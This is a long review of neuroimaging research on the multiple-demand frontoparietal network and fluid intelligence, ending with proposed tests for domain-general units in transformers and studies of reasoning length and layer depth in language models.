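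*Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network* (Tschentscher, Mitchell and Duncan, 2017) examined the brain activity behind this effect in 36 people. Each rule paired a geometric figure with a picture. When the figure appeared, participants had to watch a stream of pictures for half a minute and press a key whenever they saw the paired picture. They learned two rules before some runs and four before others, but only one applied at a time. The researchers analysed only matching stretches of the two kinds of run, so participants had the same task from moment to moment in both. All participants recalled every rule correctly before and after each run.

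When people had to keep four rules in mind, those in the lower half of the fluid intelligence scores missed more targets, though misses were rare in both groups. Their MD regions also responded less to the target and to the picture that belonged to a rule not currently in use. Responses to irrelevant pictures did not change. Everyone could recite the rules, so forgetting cannot explain the result. These participants seem to have had trouble calling up the right rule when they needed it.

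This finding also complicates the usual description of the network, in which MD activity normally rises with difficulty. Here it was lower in the more complex runs, especially in the people who found them hardest. The two findings may be compatible, because most studies compare activity over whole blocks of a task, whereas Tschentscher and colleagues measured responses to single events. The network could be more active overall during a harder task and still respond less strongly to the relevant pictures.

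A follow-up study, *Spatio-Temporal Brain Dynamic Differences in Fluid Intelligence* (Tschentscher and Sauseng, 2022), recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 40 people doing nearly the same task. Extra rules again impaired performance more in the group with lower scores. Fluid intelligence predicted the strength of a response in the left parietal lobe 200 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared. Scalp recordings measure timing well but location only roughly, so the early timing of this difference is more certain than its parietal source.

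### What the patterns of activity distinguish

If the network helps to apply rules, its activity should differ depending on which rule a person is following. Averaging activity over a whole region can hide such differences. Suppose half the voxels in a region respond more under one rule and the other half respond more under another. The region's average can be the same under both rules even though the pattern across voxels differs. Pattern analysis measures these differences in pattern.

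*Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network* (Shashidhara, Assem and colleagues, 2024) compared patterns of activity in brain scans of 37 people doing three tasks. In the first, people looked for pictures that matched the one three places earlier. In the second, the colour of a frame showed which of two judgements to make. In the third, they had to hold back a key press whenever a black shape appeared. Each task used faces in some blocks and buildings in others. For each of 360 areas of the cortex, the researchers calculated how far apart the patterns for any two conditions were. They used one scanning run to find the difference and another to confirm it, so pure noise would give an average distance of zero.

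Every area distinguished the three tasks from one another and faces from buildings. The fluid-filled spaces in the middle of the brain, which served as a check, did neither. Since even the visual and motor areas carry some information about the task, such information is not a sign of a special role. The core MD areas stood out because they separated the tasks more clearly than any other network did, although they separated faces from buildings only weakly compared with the visual areas. Some of the difference between tasks may reflect errors, because participants were right 71% of the time in the stopping task and 92% in the switching task.

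Shashidhara and colleagues chose this design because of recordings from single cells in monkeys. In one experiment, monkeys saw pairs of pictures, and a cue indicated whether to respond when the two were similar or when they were different. Some frontal cells distinguished individual pictures, but many more distinguished the rule. In another, the pattern of frontal activity changed almost completely from one stage of a task to the next, but only slightly with the picture shown. Earlier studies of activity patterns in people had also found that MD regions carry information about the stimuli, rules and responses that matter for the current task.

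Many of the monkeys' frontal cells also show mixed selectivity, meaning their response depends on a combination of task features. A hypothetical cell might fire 20 times a second when a face appears in a memory task, but five times a second for a face in any other task or a building in any task. Adding a fixed amount for "face" to a fixed amount for "memory task" cannot produce these rates. Cells like this could keep track of which things belong together. A brain that registered "face", "building", "left" and "right" only separately could not tell the rule "left for faces, right for buildings" from its reverse.

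Shashidhara and colleagues looked for such combinations in their scans. If task and picture affect the pattern independently, changing both should move it by the sum of the distances produced by changing each alone. If every combination has its own unrelated pattern, changing both should move it no further than changing one. The ratio of the combined distance to the sum would be 1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. It was at least 0.95 in every network and no lower in the MD network than elsewhere. The scans therefore provided little evidence that MD regions specialise in combinations. But each measurement averages over many cells, so the scans could easily miss combinations that individual cells respond to.

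### Assembling the steps of a puzzle

Duncan's theory of the MD network connects these findings. He proposes that the network builds a mental program for the current task step by step. At each step, it selects the relevant information and binds each piece to its correct role, so that the brain represents how the pieces relate as well as what they are.

A simple matrix puzzle shows what this involves. The top row of a grid contains a small white circle followed by a large white circle. The bottom row contains a small black triangle followed by a gap. The whole puzzle is easier to solve as three smaller ones:

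1. Shape stays the same along the top row, so the missing figure is a triangle.
2. Size goes from small to large along the top row, so the missing figure is large.
3. Shading stays the same along the top row, so the missing figure is black.

Each of these steps uses several items, each in a particular role. In the second, "size" is the feature to examine, "small to large" is the change, the black triangle is the figure to apply it to, and "large" is the result to remember. Someone could see every figure correctly and still fail by putting an item in the wrong role, for instance by giving the missing figure the shading of the top row. The person must also ignore shape and shading while working on size, then combine the three results. Harder puzzles have more features, and the person must work out which ones matter.

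On this account, goal neglect occurs when a rule that the person remembers is left out of the program. The theory also fits the finding that MD patterns differ strongly between tasks, because tasks differ mainly in how their parts fit together. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* reports that sustained activity in the same regions rises as people receive new instructions, before they have carried them out, which is expected if the network is building a program. Anatomy offers some support too. The core areas are scattered but closely connected, and they border regions with many different specialities, so they are well placed to gather and combine different kinds of information.

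The theory describes what the MD network does but not how groups of cells do it. Because almost every task has steps and parts, the theory is also compatible with MD activity in almost any task. Its claim about what makes a problem hard is easier to test. If the difficulty lies in organising the parts, people with low fluid intelligence should do much better when someone else has already divided the puzzle for them, even though they still have to solve every piece.

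### Overlapping processes without a common mechanism

Much of this research builds on an old observation that people who do better than average on one mental test usually do better than average on the others, as Anderson (2017) explains in *Binet's Error*. The psychologist Charles Spearman called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence, and a natural explanation is that all the tests depend on one mechanism. The MD network is a candidate for that mechanism. Anderson argues instead that differences between adults come mainly from how fast they process information. The time people need to see which of two lines is longer correlates at about 0.5 with their IQ. A difference in speed could affect the whole brain, in which case MD activity and test scores might rise together without either causing the other.

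Godfrey Thomson, another early psychologist, showed that tests can correlate without a common mechanism. He suggested that each test draws on a sample of many small processes, which he called bonds, and that two tests correlate to the extent that their samples overlap. For example, given three equally important and unrelated processes, *p*, *q* and *r*, test A might use *p* and *q*, test B *q* and *r*, and test C *p* and *r*. Any two tests share one of their two processes, so their scores correlate at 0.5. Factor analysis of the scores would find a single general factor, even though no process is used in all three tests.

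*Neuroimaging evidence for a network sampling theory of individual differences* (Soreq, Violante and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to the brain, treating the connections that a task calls on as Thomson's bonds. The researchers scanned 60 young adults doing 12 tasks from an intelligence test. They already knew from the scores of more than 60,000 other people how closely performance on each task was related to performance on the rest. As Thomson's view predicts, tasks whose scores were more closely related also activated more of the same brain regions. Across the 66 pairs of tasks, the two kinds of similarity correlated at 0.63.

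Each task also had its own pattern of brain activity and connectivity. Given one minute of data from a new person, a computer program correctly identified which of the 12 tasks they were doing in 74% of cases, compared with 8.3% by chance. Accuracy fell to 52% when the researchers restricted the program to regions active in all 12 tasks, which were mostly MD regions. People whose brain states were easier to identify tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.39 for connectivity across the whole cortex), but the correlation was not significant within the shared regions alone. Soreq and colleagues conclude that intelligence depends on how well the whole brain adopts the right configuration for each task. In their view, MD regions are simply the regions that take part in the most configurations.

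The advantage of using the whole cortex may come partly from signals related to seeing and moving, because the researchers compared each task with rest and the signatures therefore include these as well as reasoning. Some tasks required a single choice and others a sequence of actions, and the program could identify which kind of response a task needed about 85% of the time. Movement signals would therefore help it recognise tasks whether or not those signals are related to intelligence. The correlation of 0.63 is also compatible with a common mechanism, because all the tasks could use that mechanism while similar tasks also overlap in other ways.

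The two accounts differ most clearly in their predictions about small injuries. If the MD network carries out one kind of operation for every task, damage anywhere in it should impair much the same set of tasks, with the greatest harm to those that depend most on fluid intelligence. If the network is a place where many separate processes happen to lie close together, damage to different patches should impair different sets of tasks. Testing this would require giving a wide range of tests to many patients with small injuries in different parts of the network. The two large lesion studies could not test this because they measured reasoning with only one or two tests, and many of the injuries covered far more than a single patch.

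Tschentscher and colleagues varied the number of rules, which is a less decisive test. Duncan's theory predicts that extra rules will make a task harder even when they are never used at the same time, because the person has to pick the right one from a larger program. A supporter of the sampling view could reply that remembering four rules uses more processes than remembering two. To answer that, an experiment would have to vary how the parts of a task fit together while keeping the parts the same.

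## How general is the network, and what does it leave out?

If the MD network is only a place where many separate processes lie close together, detailed enough scans should distinguish them. To test this, several groups have scanned a few people for many hours each.

### One network or parts of three?

Ladwig, Kermani and colleagues (2026), in *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, scanned 10 adults for about two hours at rest and six hours during tasks. They used the resting data to divide each person's lateral prefrontal cortex (the outer side of the frontal lobe, in front of the motor areas) into networks, then measured which networks responded to extra demand in eight tasks: 2-back memory for things seen or heard, memory for eight rather than four locations or verbal items, the conflict tasks with digits or words, and sustained attention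 to sights or sounds.

The dorsal attention network responded in all eight tasks, the frontoparietal network in five and the cingulo-opercular network in four. These counts don't necessarily contradict the map by Assem and colleagues, which placed the whole MD core inside the frontoparietal network. In a sample of 10 people, a network can respond without reaching significance, and the count also depends on where the network borders are drawn. When Ladwig and colleagues used another published scheme, which splits the frontoparietal network in two, one part responded in all eight tasks and the other in four.

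Within one person, the maps for the eight demanding tasks correlated fairly well with one another (0.58 on average). Maps of the same task in two different people correlated at only 0.27. The participants also did tasks in understanding language, reasoning about other people's minds, and remembering or imagining events. Maps for these tasks did not correlate with one another (0.00) or with the maps for the demanding tasks (−0.02). Very different demands therefore produce a shared pattern of frontal activity that these other kinds of thinking do not.

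That pattern does not follow the outline of any single network. The strongest activity tended to lie near the borders between the three control networks, whereas language activity filled the middle of the language network. Ladwig and colleagues used signals recorded at rest to test whether the border spots belong to a fourth network that earlier studies had missed. Each spot's signal matched the rest of its own network better than it matched the active spots in the other two, which is evidence against a fourth network. But active spots were more closely linked to active spots across the border than to inactive ones there, so they may be places where the networks exchange information. Blurring between neighbouring voxels could exaggerate this effect but probably does not explain all of it, since some parts of the control networks showed little or no activity during the tasks.

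Whether the multiple-demand network is one system depends on the criterion. Its parts behave alike when tasks get harder, but at rest they belong to at least three networks.

The individual maps also show how much averaging can mislead. In a standard group map, the frontoparietal network covers 36% of the lateral prefrontal cortex in one large, continuous territory. In the 10 individuals, it covered 25% on average, and only one person had the large, continuous territory. In four people, a patch of the group map's frontoparietal territory belonged to the language network. This patch responded to language but not to spatial memory, while the frontoparietal tissue next to it responded to spatial memory but not to language. Anyone using the group map would have wrongly concluded that the frontoparietal network processes language in these people.

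### Neighbours that ignore difficulty

In *Side-by-side regions in dorsolateral prefrontal cortex estimated within the individual*, DiNicola, Sun and Buckner (2023) tested whether adjacent patches of prefrontal cortex differ in generality. They used resting scans of nine people to find three neighbouring regions: one in a frontoparietal network that they identify with the MD network, one in the language network, and one in default network A, part of the default mode network. Participants then did 2-back and 0-back memory tasks with letters, faces, scenes and words. The frontoparietal region responded to the higher memory load for all four kinds of material, while neither neighbour responded significantly for any of them.

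In a second, less artificial test of difficulty, the same people answered 180 questions about short scenarios, such as events in someone's past or future. Other volunteers rated each question for difficulty and for how much people pictured a scene to answer it. Activity in the frontoparietal region rose with difficulty (a correlation of 0.72) and was unrelated to picturing scenes (−0.02). In the default network region, activity rose with picturing scenes (0.57) and fell with difficulty (−0.40). These correlations use averages over seven to nine people per question, so they overstate how well one could predict a single person's response. They do show that frontoparietal activity rises with difficulty even when the task wasn't designed to vary it.

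*Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals* found this arrangement in several parts of the cortex, not just in one part of the frontal lobe. In each, two control regions sit next to three specialised ones, one for language, one for social reasoning, and one for places and remembered events. Researchers could therefore mistake two neighbouring regions for one general region anywhere in the MD network.

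In *Brain activation during cognitive control tasks differs substantially between people*, Michon, Zhou and colleagues (2025) scanned two people on 22 control tasks, each on two separate days, to measure how much activity maps vary. Across 112 contrasts, maps from the same person on different days correlated at 0.37 on average, and maps from the two people at 0.18. In a separate analysis, they found that differences in the shape and thickness of the cortex could not explain the gap. Two people are a very small sample, but the average correlation between people was similar (0.20) in a set of 55 people who had done four such tasks.

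However, how stable a person's map was from day to day depended on the task. The typical correlation between days was 0.65 for a 2-back task with letters but only 0.12 for a task in which people pressed a button for every letter except X. If a person's own map barely repeats, its difference from someone else's map means little. Ladwig and colleagues found that people differ more in the exact position of their activity than in which networks are active. People seem to use much the same networks for hard tasks, but the networks are arranged differently in each brain. There is therefore better evidence that the MD network as a whole is general than that any particular point on a standard map is.

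### When a harder task lowers activity

Most studies of the network average activity over whole blocks of a task. In *Domain-general demands that deactivate multiple-demand regions*, Gezici, Oymagil and colleagues (2026) looked separately at the moment a task begins.

In the first experiment, 24 people listened to blocks of 10 letters and did either a 1-back or a 3-back task. They knew which task was coming and pressed a button when they were ready. During the blocks, MD regions were more active in the harder task, as usual, but at the start of the blocks they were less active for the harder task. People waited equally long before starting both kinds of block, so extra hesitation cannot explain the difference.

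A second experiment, in which 30 people judged by touch which of two raised shapes was larger, gave a weaker result. Activity at the start was again lower for the harder blocks, but the main test, of whether the effect of difficulty changed between the start and the rest of the block, was inconclusive. The Bayes factor was 1.5, meaning the data were only 1.5 times as likely with a change as without one.

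Because the fMRI signal is slow, both experiments relied on a statistical model to separate the start of a block from the seconds that followed. The next two experiments avoided assumptions about the shape of the response by estimating activity in two-second steps. In the third experiment, one group looked at nine pictures, silently counted the 3-back matches and reported the total at the end. Their MD activity fell when the sequence began and then climbed. Another group pressed a button for each picture at their own pace. Their activity rose from the start but ended lower than the first group's. These two groups differed in timing and pictures as well as difficulty, so this comparison is hard to interpret by itself. A third group, who counted 2-back matches among six pictures, had a task much more like the first group's and showed a smaller initial fall.

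The fourth experiment is the most informative because the same 30 people did both versions and the harder one demanded more memory from the outset. Each episode had four steps:

1. Memorise the angle of one line (easy) or two lines (hard).
2. Memorise the angles of two other lines.
3. Reproduce the angle of a line from step 2.
4. Reproduce the angle of a line from step 1.

In most MD regions, the hard version produced less activity than the easier one at step 1 and more at step 2. The step 1 result conflicts with the idea that memory load always raises MD activity. In some regions the difference also reversed between steps 3 and 4, which Gezici and colleagues had not predicted. They suggest that people treated recall as the start of a new episode, which is reasonable but needs a separate test.

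Pupil size followed the same pattern in a fifth experiment with the same four steps. Pupils usually widen with mental effort, but here they were narrower at step 1 of the hard version and wider at step 2. The difference was present before the lines appeared, so the extra line on the screen cannot have caused it.

Gezici and colleagues propose that people begin an extended task by setting up a program to organise all of it, and that setting up a more complex program lowers activity further. In Duncan's theory, the MD network itself assembles a mental program. If it did most of that work at the start, a harder task should produce more activity in the network at that point, not less. A version of the theory in which the network adds to the program throughout the task fits better, because activity rose as the task went on. However, the experiments did not observe a program directly, and the initial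 fall could come from the brain clearing away unrelated activity before starting the task.

It is safer to define the network as the regions that are more active, on average over a stretch of work, in the harder version of many different tasks. The findings rule out defining it as the regions that are active whenever a task is hard. Standard localizers still work under the safer definition because they use long blocks, in which the later rise outweighs the brief fall. The fall doesn't make the network look less general, since it appeared with sounds, pictures and lines, and more weakly with touch. Every MD region that Gezici and colleagues examined showed it, with no detectable difference between regions in the frontoparietal and cingulo-opercular networks.

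### Why language does not depend on it

Understanding a sentence seems to require the abilities people associate with the MD network. Someone reading "The keys to the cabinet are" must keep "keys" in mind until they reach the verb and suppress the nearer noun, "cabinet".

In Fedorenko and colleagues' study of Broca's area, the language patch was easier to tell apart from the domain-general tissue around it at the front than at the rear. At the front, the harder spatial memory task lowered the signal in the language patch by 0.33 percentage points and raised it by 0.46 in the domain-general tissue. At the rear, the two exceptions, verbal memory and Stroop, each raised the signal in the language patch by 0.28 points, nearly as much as the patch's preference for sentences over nonwords (0.32). Both tasks used words, but so did one of the conflict tasks, which had no effect there.

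A much larger study, *The Domain-General Multiple Demand (MD) Network Does Not Support Core Aspects*, combined 30 experiments on words and sentences, with 481 participants, to test whether the MD network helps with comprehension itself. MD regions were active in many of the experiments, but they responded more to lists of unconnected words than to sentences, the opposite of the language network's pattern. They also responded more when participants had an explicit task than when they only read or listened. In many of the experiments without a task, MD activity was no higher than when people looked at a fixation point, although the language network responded strongly. The comparison with fixation matters because a contrast between two language conditions could miss MD activity common to both.

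*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* (2026) tested one group of 52 people on sentences and lists of nonwords under six sets of instructions, which ranged from simply reading to answering questions that required close attention to meaning. The language network responded strongly to sentences in every condition. The MD network responded to both sentences and nonwords when there was a task to do. MD activity in a language experiment may therefore reflect the instructions more than the language.

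Tuckute and colleagues note reports of MD activity in some cases of effortful perception and comprehension. The network may help when speech or text is hard to make out, even if ordinary sentences do not need it.

Remembering, predicting and building structures are useful in many domains. *Similarity of Computations Across Domains Does Not Imply Shared Implementation* argues that the circuits that store knowledge of words and grammar also carry out these operations on that knowledge, rather than a single set of general circuits doing so for every domain. The language network would then have its own short-term memory for the word "keys", separate from the memory that holds a row of digits. If this is right, researchers cannot predict which regions a task will use from a description such as "requires working memory", and have to measure the regions' activity.

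### Code, rules and syllogisms

Computer code helps distinguish the two networks because, like language, it consists of written symbols arranged by strict rules of grammar, but a reader must also work out what the program will do. Ivanova and colleagues concluded in 2020 that understanding code relies mainly on the MD network. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning reveals that the language of thought*, cite several studies in which code engaged the MD network but not the language network. They suggest that the difference may be due to the kind of meaning, since sentences mostly describe the world, while code, mathematics and logic mostly express abstract relations.

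The researchers' own experiment on inductive reasoning, or finding a general rule from examples, comes close to programming. Participants saw a list of numbers turn into another list and had to guess the rule, such as "reverse the order" or "add 2 to every number". Each rule could be written as a short program. In the comparison condition, the researchers told participants the rule and asked them only to apply it. MD regions responded strongly to the search for a rule and to harder puzzles that asked people to find the odd one out of four geometric patterns.

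The language network responded only slightly to the search for a rule and not significantly to the harder puzzles. Kean and colleagues then tested two people who had lost most of their grammar after extensive left-hemisphere damage. One solved 19 of 25 number rules and the other 39 of 40, comparable to healthy people. Both scored well above average for their age on matrix puzzles. These two cases show that an adult can do such reasoning with severely damaged language, but not how people first learn to do it.

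The results were different for deductive reasoning, or working out what follows from given statements. Participants judged short arguments, some easier and some harder. An easier one might be: "If the box is heavy, it is not red. The box is heavy. So it is not red." A harder one might start with the same sentence but continue: "The box is red. So it is not heavy." People were slower and less accurate on the harder arguments, but neither the MD network nor the language network responded more to them, although other frontal and parietal areas did.

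This is a direct exception to the rule that MD activity rises with difficulty. Deduction may still need the network, since both kinds of argument might engage it equally. But the result suggests that what makes one argument harder than the other differs from what makes eight digits harder to remember than four.

Earlier studies disagree about where in the brain deduction takes place. *Partially dissociative role of the left inferior frontal gyrus* describes one scanning study that found more activity in the left inferior frontal gyrus during deduction than during induction, and another that linked deduction mainly to the right-hemisphere counterparts of the language regions. A pooled analysis found that the areas involved depend on the form of the argument. Results in the left inferior frontal gyrus are particularly hard to interpret without a localizer in each person, because the gyrus includes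 Broca's area, which contains both language and MD tissue.

*A right frontal network for analogical and deductive reasoning* (2025) links deduction to the right frontal lobe instead. In its example of a deductive problem, Mary is braver than John, John is braver than Michael, and the person must decide whether Mary is braver than Michael. A person can solve this by arranging the three people in order and holding that order in mind, which resembles the memory tasks that engage the MD network. The if-then arguments that Kean and colleagues used require no such ordering. Deduction may therefore be too broad a category to assign to one network, and the different findings may all be correct for the problems that produced them. Researchers could test this by locating each person's MD regions and giving the same people both types of problem.

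### Falling blocks and false beliefs

The brain regions involved in physical reasoning overlap only partly with the MD network. In *Intuitive physical reasoning is not mediated by linguistic nor exclusively domain-general abstract representations* (2025), Kean, Fung and colleagues scanned 40 people while they watched videos of unstable block towers. In one condition, participants judged whether more blocks would land on the red or the green half of the floor if the tower fell. In the other, they judged whether the tower contained more yellow or more blue blocks. Both conditions used the same videos and were about equally difficult, so regions that respond only to difficulty should respond similarly in both.

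A set of frontal and parietal areas responded more when people predicted the fall than when they judged colour. Many of these areas lie in the same parts of the brain as the MD network. In the 29 people who also did the spatial memory task, most of these areas responded more to the harder version of that task. The MD regions showed only a small preference for predicting the fall, and it was significant in only a few places. The physical and memory tasks produced different fine-grained patterns of activity. The areas for physical reasoning did not overlap with the language network.

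Because the two judgements were matched for difficulty, they may have engaged the MD network equally. The experiment is therefore better evidence that physical reasoning uses something beyond the MD network than that it makes little use of the network. Kean and colleagues conclude only that physical reasoning does not rely exclusively on the abstract reasoning that the network supports. They also cite a behavioural study in which people's skill at physical reasoning was separable from their fluid intelligence. Pramod, Hutchinson and Kanwisher (2025) also separate the two in *Intuitive physical and domain-general reasoning are dissociable in the human brain*.

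These areas may not all be specific to physical content. When Fischer and colleagues introduced the tower task in 2016, they also asked people to make physical or social judgements about two moving dots. Only the areas in the upper frontal and parietal lobes responded more to the physical judgements than to the social ones. The remaining areas may respond to some other feature of the tower task, such as imagining movement.

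Reasoning about beliefs is easier to separate from the MD network. In the 10 people whom Ladwig and colleagues scanned, it mainly activated default network B, another part of the default mode network. The frontal regions of default network B border the control networks but don't merge with them. The usual test, which contrasts false beliefs with outdated photographs, has the same weakness as the tower task, because both kinds of story require readers to follow a plot and answer a question. The test shows that thinking about beliefs depends on regions outside the MD network, but not whether a complicated story, with several people who hold different beliefs, would also engage the MD network.

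The following table gives the regions that respond most to each type of task in people.

| Type of task | Regions that respond most |
|---|---|
| Holding more in memory, arithmetic, suppressing a habitual response | MD network |
| Reading or hearing sentences | Language network |
| Understanding computer code | MD network |
| Finding a rule from examples, solving matrix puzzles | MD network |
| Judging if-then arguments | Frontal and parietal areas outside the MD and language networks (contested) |
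| Predicting how objects will fall | Frontal and parietal areas that partly overlap with the MD network (contested) |
| Reasoning about beliefs | Theory of mind network, including default network B |
| Remembering or imagining scenes | Default network A |

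## What would count as a domain-general unit in a transformer?

The findings on the MD network suggest four tests for a counterpart in a transformer. A unit, or a set of units, should pass all of them:

1. It responds more to the hard version than to the easy version of several unlike tasks.
2. Removing it makes the model worse at those tasks.
3. The harm is greater on hard problems than on easy ones.
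4. After the removal, the model still writes fluent language and solves easy problems.

The first test copies the brain localizers, but "responds more" needs a more careful definition in a model. Residual-stream values can be positive or negative, and neither sign indicates more processing. A value that falls from −1 to −3 on harder problems is as informative as one that rises from 1 to 3. Researchers must decide in advance whether to count only increases or any consistent change.

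If the units do the extra work that hard problems require, removing them might lower accuracy from 98% to 97% on one-digit sums and from 80% to 50% on four-digit sums. But accuracy on hard problems may fall more whichever units are removed, so researchers also need to remove other units that matter just as much to the model's output and check that the pattern of losses is different. The test of fluency excludes units that the model needs to read any prompt. A small loss on easy problems shouldn't disqualify a set of units, since even easy tasks activate most of the MD core in people.

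The MD network itself has clearly passed only the first test, because the large lesion studies used too few reasoning tasks to show whether it passes the others.

### Why every task has to pass separately

Suppose researchers measure three units on three tasks and subtract each unit's activity on the easy version from its activity on the hard version. The results might look like this:

| Unit | Arithmetic | Spatial memory | Finding a rule | Mean | Smallest |
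|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 4 | −3 | 2 | −3 |

All three units have the same mean, but only B responds to difficulty in every task. A is an arithmetic unit, and if its response to arithmetic were 9 instead of 6, a ranking by mean would place it above B. A conjunction like the one Assem and colleagues used avoids this problem by requiring a clear difference in each task separately. The effect of removing units should also be tested in each task, because an average loss of 10 percentage points could be a loss of 30 in arithmetic and none in the other tasks.

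Requiring a unit to pass a test on every task can miss real cases. If each of three independent measurements has an 80% chance of detecting a true effect, all three will detect it only 51% of the time. With 10 tasks, this falls to 11%. But the requirement is rarely met by chance. If researchers take the top 1% of LLaMA-3-8B's 131,072 residual-stream values for each of three unrelated tasks, they should expect about 0.13 values to appear in all three lists. Even a few shared values would therefore be surprising. However, the same position in neighbouring layers holds nearly the same number, so a single coincidence can show up as several shared values.

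A more serious problem arises when all the hard versions differ from the easy ones in the same irrelevant way. If they are all longer, a unit that responds to length will pass the conjunction. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), problem length correlated at 0.67 with how long people took to answer. The tasks therefore need to differ in what makes them hard as well as in their content.

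### More tokens instead of stronger activity

A transformer does nearly the same amount of computation for every token. LLaMA-3-8B sends each token through all 32 layers whether it is completing "2 + 2 =" or a difficult proof. The main variation comes from attention, which takes more computation when there is more earlier text. Calculating a neuron's activation takes the same amount of computation whether the result is 0 or 10.

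Brain cells use more energy when they are active. Han and colleagues note that the brain consumes roughly 20% of the body's energy, whereas nothing in a language model's training penalises the number of active neurons. It is therefore not obvious why a model would keep some units inactive until it is given a hard problem.

A transformer can, however, do more computation by writing more text. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each new token becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can use its fixed stack of layers again and build on earlier results. Extra effort may then appear as longer text, without unusually strong activity at any single token.

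De Varda and colleagues (2025), in *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, compared the length of this written reasoning with the time people took on the same problems. The version published in PNAS used seven tasks: arithmetic with digits, arithmetic with number words, syllogisms, judging whether statements are consistent, relational reasoning, intuitive judgements about causes, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, a person sees pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that changes the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

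*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports that token counts for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 correlated with human response times at 0.57 on average within a task and at 0.97 across the seven tasks. Arithmetic took the least effort and ARC the most for both people and models, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*. The 0.97 correlation is less impressive than it looks because it comes from only seven points. The correlation within tasks is more informative, and it accounts for about a third of the variation between problems.

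The relationship between reasoning tokens and human response times does not hold for every task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* still found it after removing the effect of prompt length, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 items built from invented words, found no general match.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) objected in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment* that a correlation does not show that the extra tokens help. When they changed the effort setting of GPT-OSS-120B, its accuracy hardly changed in five of six tasks. The model also wrote long passages about trivial sums, so the length of its output might reflect learned wordiness.

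Hu and Wang repeated this kind of experiment with two GPT-OSS models and three effort settings. The setting barely changed the length of the reasoning on arithmetic and changed it only modestly on other tasks, so it was a poor way to test whether extra reasoning helps. The comparisons between settings were also statistically inconclusive. The study gives better evidence against simple wordiness as an explanation for longer reasoning. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder kind of sum, such as one with three numbers instead of two. Carrying a digit slowed people significantly when the sums used digits but not when they used words, and the larger model's reasoning lengths followed the same pattern.

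Even if reasoning length follows difficulty, it may not measure useful work. In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) reanalysed the data that de Varda and colleagues released to examine which problems take longer and, separately, whether the longer attempts at a given problem succeed. On the ARC puzzles, reasoning length rose with human response time, though the correlations were weak (0.16 to 0.30 for five models). When people attempted the same puzzle, successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than failed ones, but the models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. At similar lengths, the models' failed attempts also contained more phrases such as "wait" and "actually".

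The difference was similar for intuitive judgements but less clear for relational reasoning, where each model made only five to eight errors. Successful relational reasoning attempts were longer for both people and models when Wang analysed them separately. Each model attempted each problem once, so the analysis compares different models on the same problem and cannot show how the length of one model's attempts differs between success and failure. Still, the ARC results suggest that researchers looking for units linked to long reasoning could find units linked to errors.

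Longer reasoning also makes a simple contrast between hard and easy problems difficult to interpret. A unit might have an activation of 2.0 on every reasoning token, both in an easy problem with 100 tokens and in a hard one with 400. Its average activation is the same in both, so the contrast is zero, even though the unit is active on four times as many tokens in the hard problem. Adding up the activations gives 200 and 800, but the total would rise for almost any unit, including one that handles commas. Researchers would have to remove the unit throughout the reasoning and see whether the answers to hard problems get worse.

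*On Reasoning Strength Planning in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identified directions in the activations of reasoning models that directly affect how long they reason. A direction is a pattern across many units, which researchers can strengthen or weaken by adding a list of numbers to the residual stream. These directions worked mainly by changing the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. Such a mechanism helps determine how much effort a model uses, but it could keep the reasoning going without carrying out any of its steps.

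### Do harder problems use more layers?

Effort could also appear within a single token if more of the layers did useful work on hard problems. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B. They skipped one layer at a time for the earlier part of a text and measured how much this changed what later layers did for the tokens that followed. If *e*ₗ is the importance of layer *l* by this measure, the depth score is

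*d* = (Σₗ *l* × *e*ₗ) / (Σₗ *e*ₗ)

For a model with four layers of importance 3, 3, 1 and 1, the score is 16/8 = 2. If a harder problem reversed these numbers, making the later layers more important, the score would be 24/8 = 3.

Csordás and colleagues found no such shift. The score stayed about the same across difficulty levels in a set of mathematics problems, and across questions that required different numbers of linked facts. In general, the second half of the layers had little effect on later tokens and mostly adjusted the prediction of the next one. With only 20 examples per level, the study could have missed a small effect.

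Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, obtained similar results with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated the layer at which each model's prediction began to settle on tests of everyday language, school mathematics and competition mathematics. For a 64-layer model, one estimate gave layers 60, 58 and 58 respectively. Models trained for long reasoning used no more of their depth than the models they came from, which fits the idea that their extra computation goes into generating more tokens. However, the measures were unstable, and for one small model the same estimate gave layers 20, 1 and 24.

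Both studies averaged over all the tokens of an answer, many of which are routine even in a hard problem. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using problems with one-word answers. The models read a short family story, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and had to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's". Each story had a chain of two to 10 relationships.

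The researchers converted the residual stream after each layer directly into a prediction, skipping the remaining layers. In several of the larger models, the right answer began to appear several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed little difference, but they also solved few of the problems. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from these models limited, and found a clearer effect in models they had trained further on the task. Csordás and colleagues trained small models on mathematics from scratch and also saw them use more depth for later steps, so the architecture does not prevent it.

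*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) likewise reports that models finish easier parts of a task in earlier layers. When a model answers a multiple-choice question, for example, it narrows its prediction to the permitted letters before settling on one. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures effort as the share of tokens whose predictions settle only in the deep layers. This share correlated strongly with accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science problems.

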